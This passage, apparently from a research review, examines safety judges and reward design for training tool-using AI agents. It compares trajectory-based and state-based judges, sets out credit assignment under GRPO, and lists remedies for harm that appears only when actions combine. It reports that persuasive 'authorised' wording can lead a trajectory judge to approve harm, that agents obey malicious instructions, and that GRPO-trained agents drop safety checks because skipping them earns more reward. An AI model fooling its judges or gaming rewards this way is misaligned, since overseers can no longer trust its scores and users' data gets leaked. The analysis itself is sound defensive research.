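*TRACE* processes the finished record as a whole. One model compresses the record into 16 learned vectors meant to capture signs of risk, and a second model uses the vectors and the original record to classify the attempt as safe or unsafe. Hong and colleagues compared *TRACE* with a running-memory method on LongSafety, a benchmark whose contexts can exceed 8,000 words. As the context grew, the memory method's safety score fell from about 78% to 55%, while *TRACE*'s fell only from 79% to 76%.

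On R-Judge, which has shorter agent records, the two methods were nearly equal, with 92.6% and 93.4% accuracy for one model. The gain seems to come mainly from long contexts, but the LongSafety examples are written passages rather than tool calls. *TRACE* also gives one verdict for the whole record, and people can't read the vectors, so a trainer wouldn't learn which calls caused the problem.

Judges built for chat can miss evidence even in short records. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested several on 500 agent trajectories averaging about nine turns. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, found only 6.8% of the unsafe trajectories, although every trajectory it flagged was unsafe. According to the paper, it missed so many because such classifiers often overlook unsafe steps in the middle of a trajectory. A small model trained on whole trajectories found 95.6%, but the same process generated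 its training data and the test data, using different tools for each.

### Harm that shows only in the final state

Sometimes even the full record doesn't contain the evidence. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives an example in which an agent emails a presentation to the group the user named. The record looks routine, but the group includes an external address. `list-07` poses the same problem.

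Setia and colleagues compared two judges that used the same model and the same definitions of harm. The trajectory judge read the agent's calls and final message. The state judge saw neither, but could use read-only tools to inspect the environment after the attempt. Across three test environments, both judges reached a verdict on 127 attempts that had caused harm.

| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it |
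|---|---|---|
| Trajectory judge caught it | 66 | 10 |
| Trajectory judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

The trajectory judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge caught 78%, and at least one of them caught 86%. Flagging an attempt whenever either judge flagged it produced 15 false alarms on 86 harmless attempts, compared with 6 for the trajectory judge alone.

The benefit of the state judge depended on the environment. In a web browser, where a click reveals little about its effect, the state judge caught 95% of harms, while the trajectory judge caught 23%. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, the state judge caught slightly fewer than the trajectory judge (64% against 67%). The agent sometimes misbehaved there by obeying a malicious instruction without changing anything.

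A single judge given both kinds of evidence caught 69% of harms on OS-Harm, compared with 77% for the two separate judges together. The combined judge also investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per attempt compared with the state judge's 24.1, apparently because it already had an account of what the agent did. The drop in tool calls is clear and consistent, though the difference in detection is small.

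The state judge also fails to detect some harms. It missed a deletion because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the attempt would have solved this. It also missed a keylogging attack whose effect hadn't yet appeared. In the feedback task, it could find customer data in a sent message, but it might not notice that the agent had opened `customers.csv` unnecessarily, because reading a file often leaves no trace.

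The agent can't talk the state judge into approving an action, an advantage that matters particularly for training. In a small test, Setia and colleagues kept the harmful action the same and added wording to the task that presented the action as authorised. The trajectory judge caught four of six harms without the added wording and one with it, while the state judge caught all six both times. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few attempts, but it fits the evidence from reward hacking that judges accept persuasive claims.

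Setia and colleagues suggest running their state judge once over a set of tasks to find harms that existing programs miss, then writing new programs to catch them. They don't recommend using the judge continuously, since it is expensive and its verdicts can vary. Their approach would suit GRPO, which needs scores for many thousands of attempts. The study used the judge only to detect harm, not as a reward.

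### Which call should lose the points?

If the judge detects the leak, it could penalize the email, since that is when the data left the company, or the step where the agent copied customer records into the summary. Reading the file also made the leak possible, but may have been justified.

Published definitions disagree on whether a harmful sequence must contain an unsafe step. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's formal definition, every action is safe in its immediate context, but the sequence is still a violation. *AgentDoG* calls a trajectory unsafe only if at least one of its steps is unsafe. The two definitions can be reconciled if the judge sees the whole history when it grades each step. In a file leak, for example, sending the file would then count as an unsafe step. If the judge sees only recent steps, the leak could count as safe under *AgentDoG*'s definition.

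The trainer can penalise the whole attempt instead of a single action. Suppose a group has four attempts, one for each combination of reading and sending. The attempt that does both is a leak and scores −1, and the others score 0. GRPO gives the three harmless attempts an advantage of +0.58 and the leak −1.73. Sending therefore gets +0.58 if the agent hasn't read the file and −1.73 if it has. The agent can learn this distinction because its choices depend on what it has already done.

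The penalty for reading, which averages −0.58 in this group, seems unfair but disappears once the agent stops sending customer data after reading the file. A fixed penalty on reading would remain. The agent could also avoid the penalty by never opening the file, so the training set needs tasks that require the file and a rubric that rewards completing them.

Blaming individual calls might speed up learning, as it did in DRACO, but the judge has to choose the right ones. Setia and colleagues reproduced a test of this from OS-Harm. In 39 attempts where a judge and a human annotator both found a violation, they chose the same step 77% of the time and were 0.85 steps apart on average. This is fairly encouraging, but the test doesn't separate harms caused by one action from harms caused by a combination.

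*AgentDoG* describes a way to trace an action back to earlier steps. It measures how much each step $s_i$ raised the probability of the final action $a$ under a model $\pi$:

$$\Delta_i=\log \pi(a\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-\log \pi(a\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

In one case, a user asks an agent to send money to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, assumes the user means a coworker, and pays him without asking. The method gives the unsafe assumption a positive score, but it gives higher scores to the harmless search for the name and to the search results. A step can make a bad action more likely without being a mistake. In the feedback task, reading the customer file would probably score highly for the same reason, so using these scores as penalties would discourage legitimate reading. The paper illustrates the method with a few cases and doesn't use it to train agents.

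### Remedies for training

A rubric can refer to accumulated state without adopting all of Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules. An item for `send_email` might require that the attachment contain nothing from files its recipients may not see. This is better than flagging the rest of the attempt once the agent has opened `customers.csv`, which would make every later email suspicious. In a simulation, the trainer can fill `customers.csv` with invented names and have a program search all outgoing messages for them. The program would catch copied records, but a judge would still have to look for paraphrased personal details.

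A simpler approach is to set rules about the order of actions, such as requiring the agent to look up a mailing list's members before sending anything to it. *RUBAS* includes such rules in a reward for whole trajectories, but it limits training conversations to four turns and doesn't test the rules separately. A rule that forbids any email after the agent has read the customer file would block legitimate work.

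A rubric can include a strict item for the whole attempt as well as items for single calls. This item might set the total score to zero if an outsider received customer data by any route. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) has the closest test of such a reward, using a classifier's score for the harm in a whole conversation. However, the score is used to train a monitor that intervenes in chats, not an agent that calls tools.

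| Remedy | Main weakness | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Items about accumulated state | Someone must decide what to track | Detector only (Dhodapkar and Pishori) |
| Ordering rules | The agent can make the required call and ignore the result | Part of a reward (*RUBAS*), without a separate test |
| Strict item for the whole attempt | One wrong verdict removes all credit | A related harm score served as a reward for a monitor |
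| Scoring in hindsight | The judge may blame the wrong call | Reward for completing tasks (DRACO), not tested on combined harm |
| Inspecting the final state | Cost and false alarms | Detector only (Setia and colleagues) |

None of these studies isolates how any of the five remedies, used as a training reward for a tool-using agent, affects harm that appears only when actions are combined.

Detecting the harm may not be enough either if it is rare. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to pay more attention to rare bad outcomes, studies tasks in which acting without checking causes harm in only about 10% of episodes. Acting without checking takes fewer steps and earned a higher average reward on all three benchmarks, even though the agent had skipped the check in every harmful episode. Agents trained with GRPO gradually stopped making the few checks they had made before and became less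 safe.

The same could happen with `list-07`. Suppose the extra step of looking up the members lowers the agent's score by 0.15 points, and the list includes an outsider in one task out of ten. If a leak scores 0, an agent that never checks averages 0.90, while one that always checks averages 0.85. Checking would score higher on average only if a leak scored below −0.5, so a strict item that only removes the credit for the attempt is too weak here.

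Even a larger penalty may not help in ordinary GRPO, which divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose all attempts in a group face the same list and half of them check it. Sending without checking then gets an advantage of +1 in nine groups out of ten and −1 in the tenth, however severe the penalty is. Leaving out the division, as CM2 does, would make the advantage depend on the size of the penalty. The trainer could also include more tasks in which the list contains an outsider, so that the agent encounters the harm often enough to learn from it.
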